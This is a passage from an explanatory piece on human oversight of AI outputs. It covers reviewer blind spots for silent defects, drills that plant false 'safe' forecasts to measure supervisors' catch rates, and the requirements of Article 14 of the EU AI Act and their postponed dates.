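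A more specific question could reduce this problem. The participants who found silent defects mostly did so by working out what might fail and then testing it. The system could ask "What could these two items do to each other, and how do you know?" instead of "What will happen?" An answer of "I don't know" would be a reason to refer the move to a specialist. Answering the more specific question takes time, so it makes sense only for moves that are outside the envelope or have high stakes.

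### Measuring the reviewers

An operator can test its own supervisors instead of relying on studies of programmers and volunteers. In occasional drills, it could replace a correct forecast with a false "safe", record whether the supervisor objects, and stop the action either way. If a supervisor catches 8 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for her true catch rate is about 19% to 64%. Pooling results from several supervisors would give a more precise average.

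Drills may also make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that immediately followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence at best. Learning their results seems to have helped more. After participants saw the results of their first three solutions, the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may account for some of the gain. Their average confidence hardly changed.

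### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as certain systems used in employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. According to the text of Article 14 published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output, and to interpret outputs, disregard or override them, and intervene. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

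*Article 14* requires a stronger check for some biometric identification systems: at least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. For high-risk AI embedded in products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a European leasing federation.

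Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of errors that overseers must catch. Mitchell and colleagues criticize such frameworks more broadly for listing what overseers must be able to do while giving little attention to whether people can realistically do it at each decision. Awareness of limitations is a weak safeguard by itself, since the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* knew that the checks were limited and still trusted them. For a world model used in a high-risk system, the duty to make limitations understandable is more useful, because a provider could hardly meet it without telling the overseer which combinations the tests left out.
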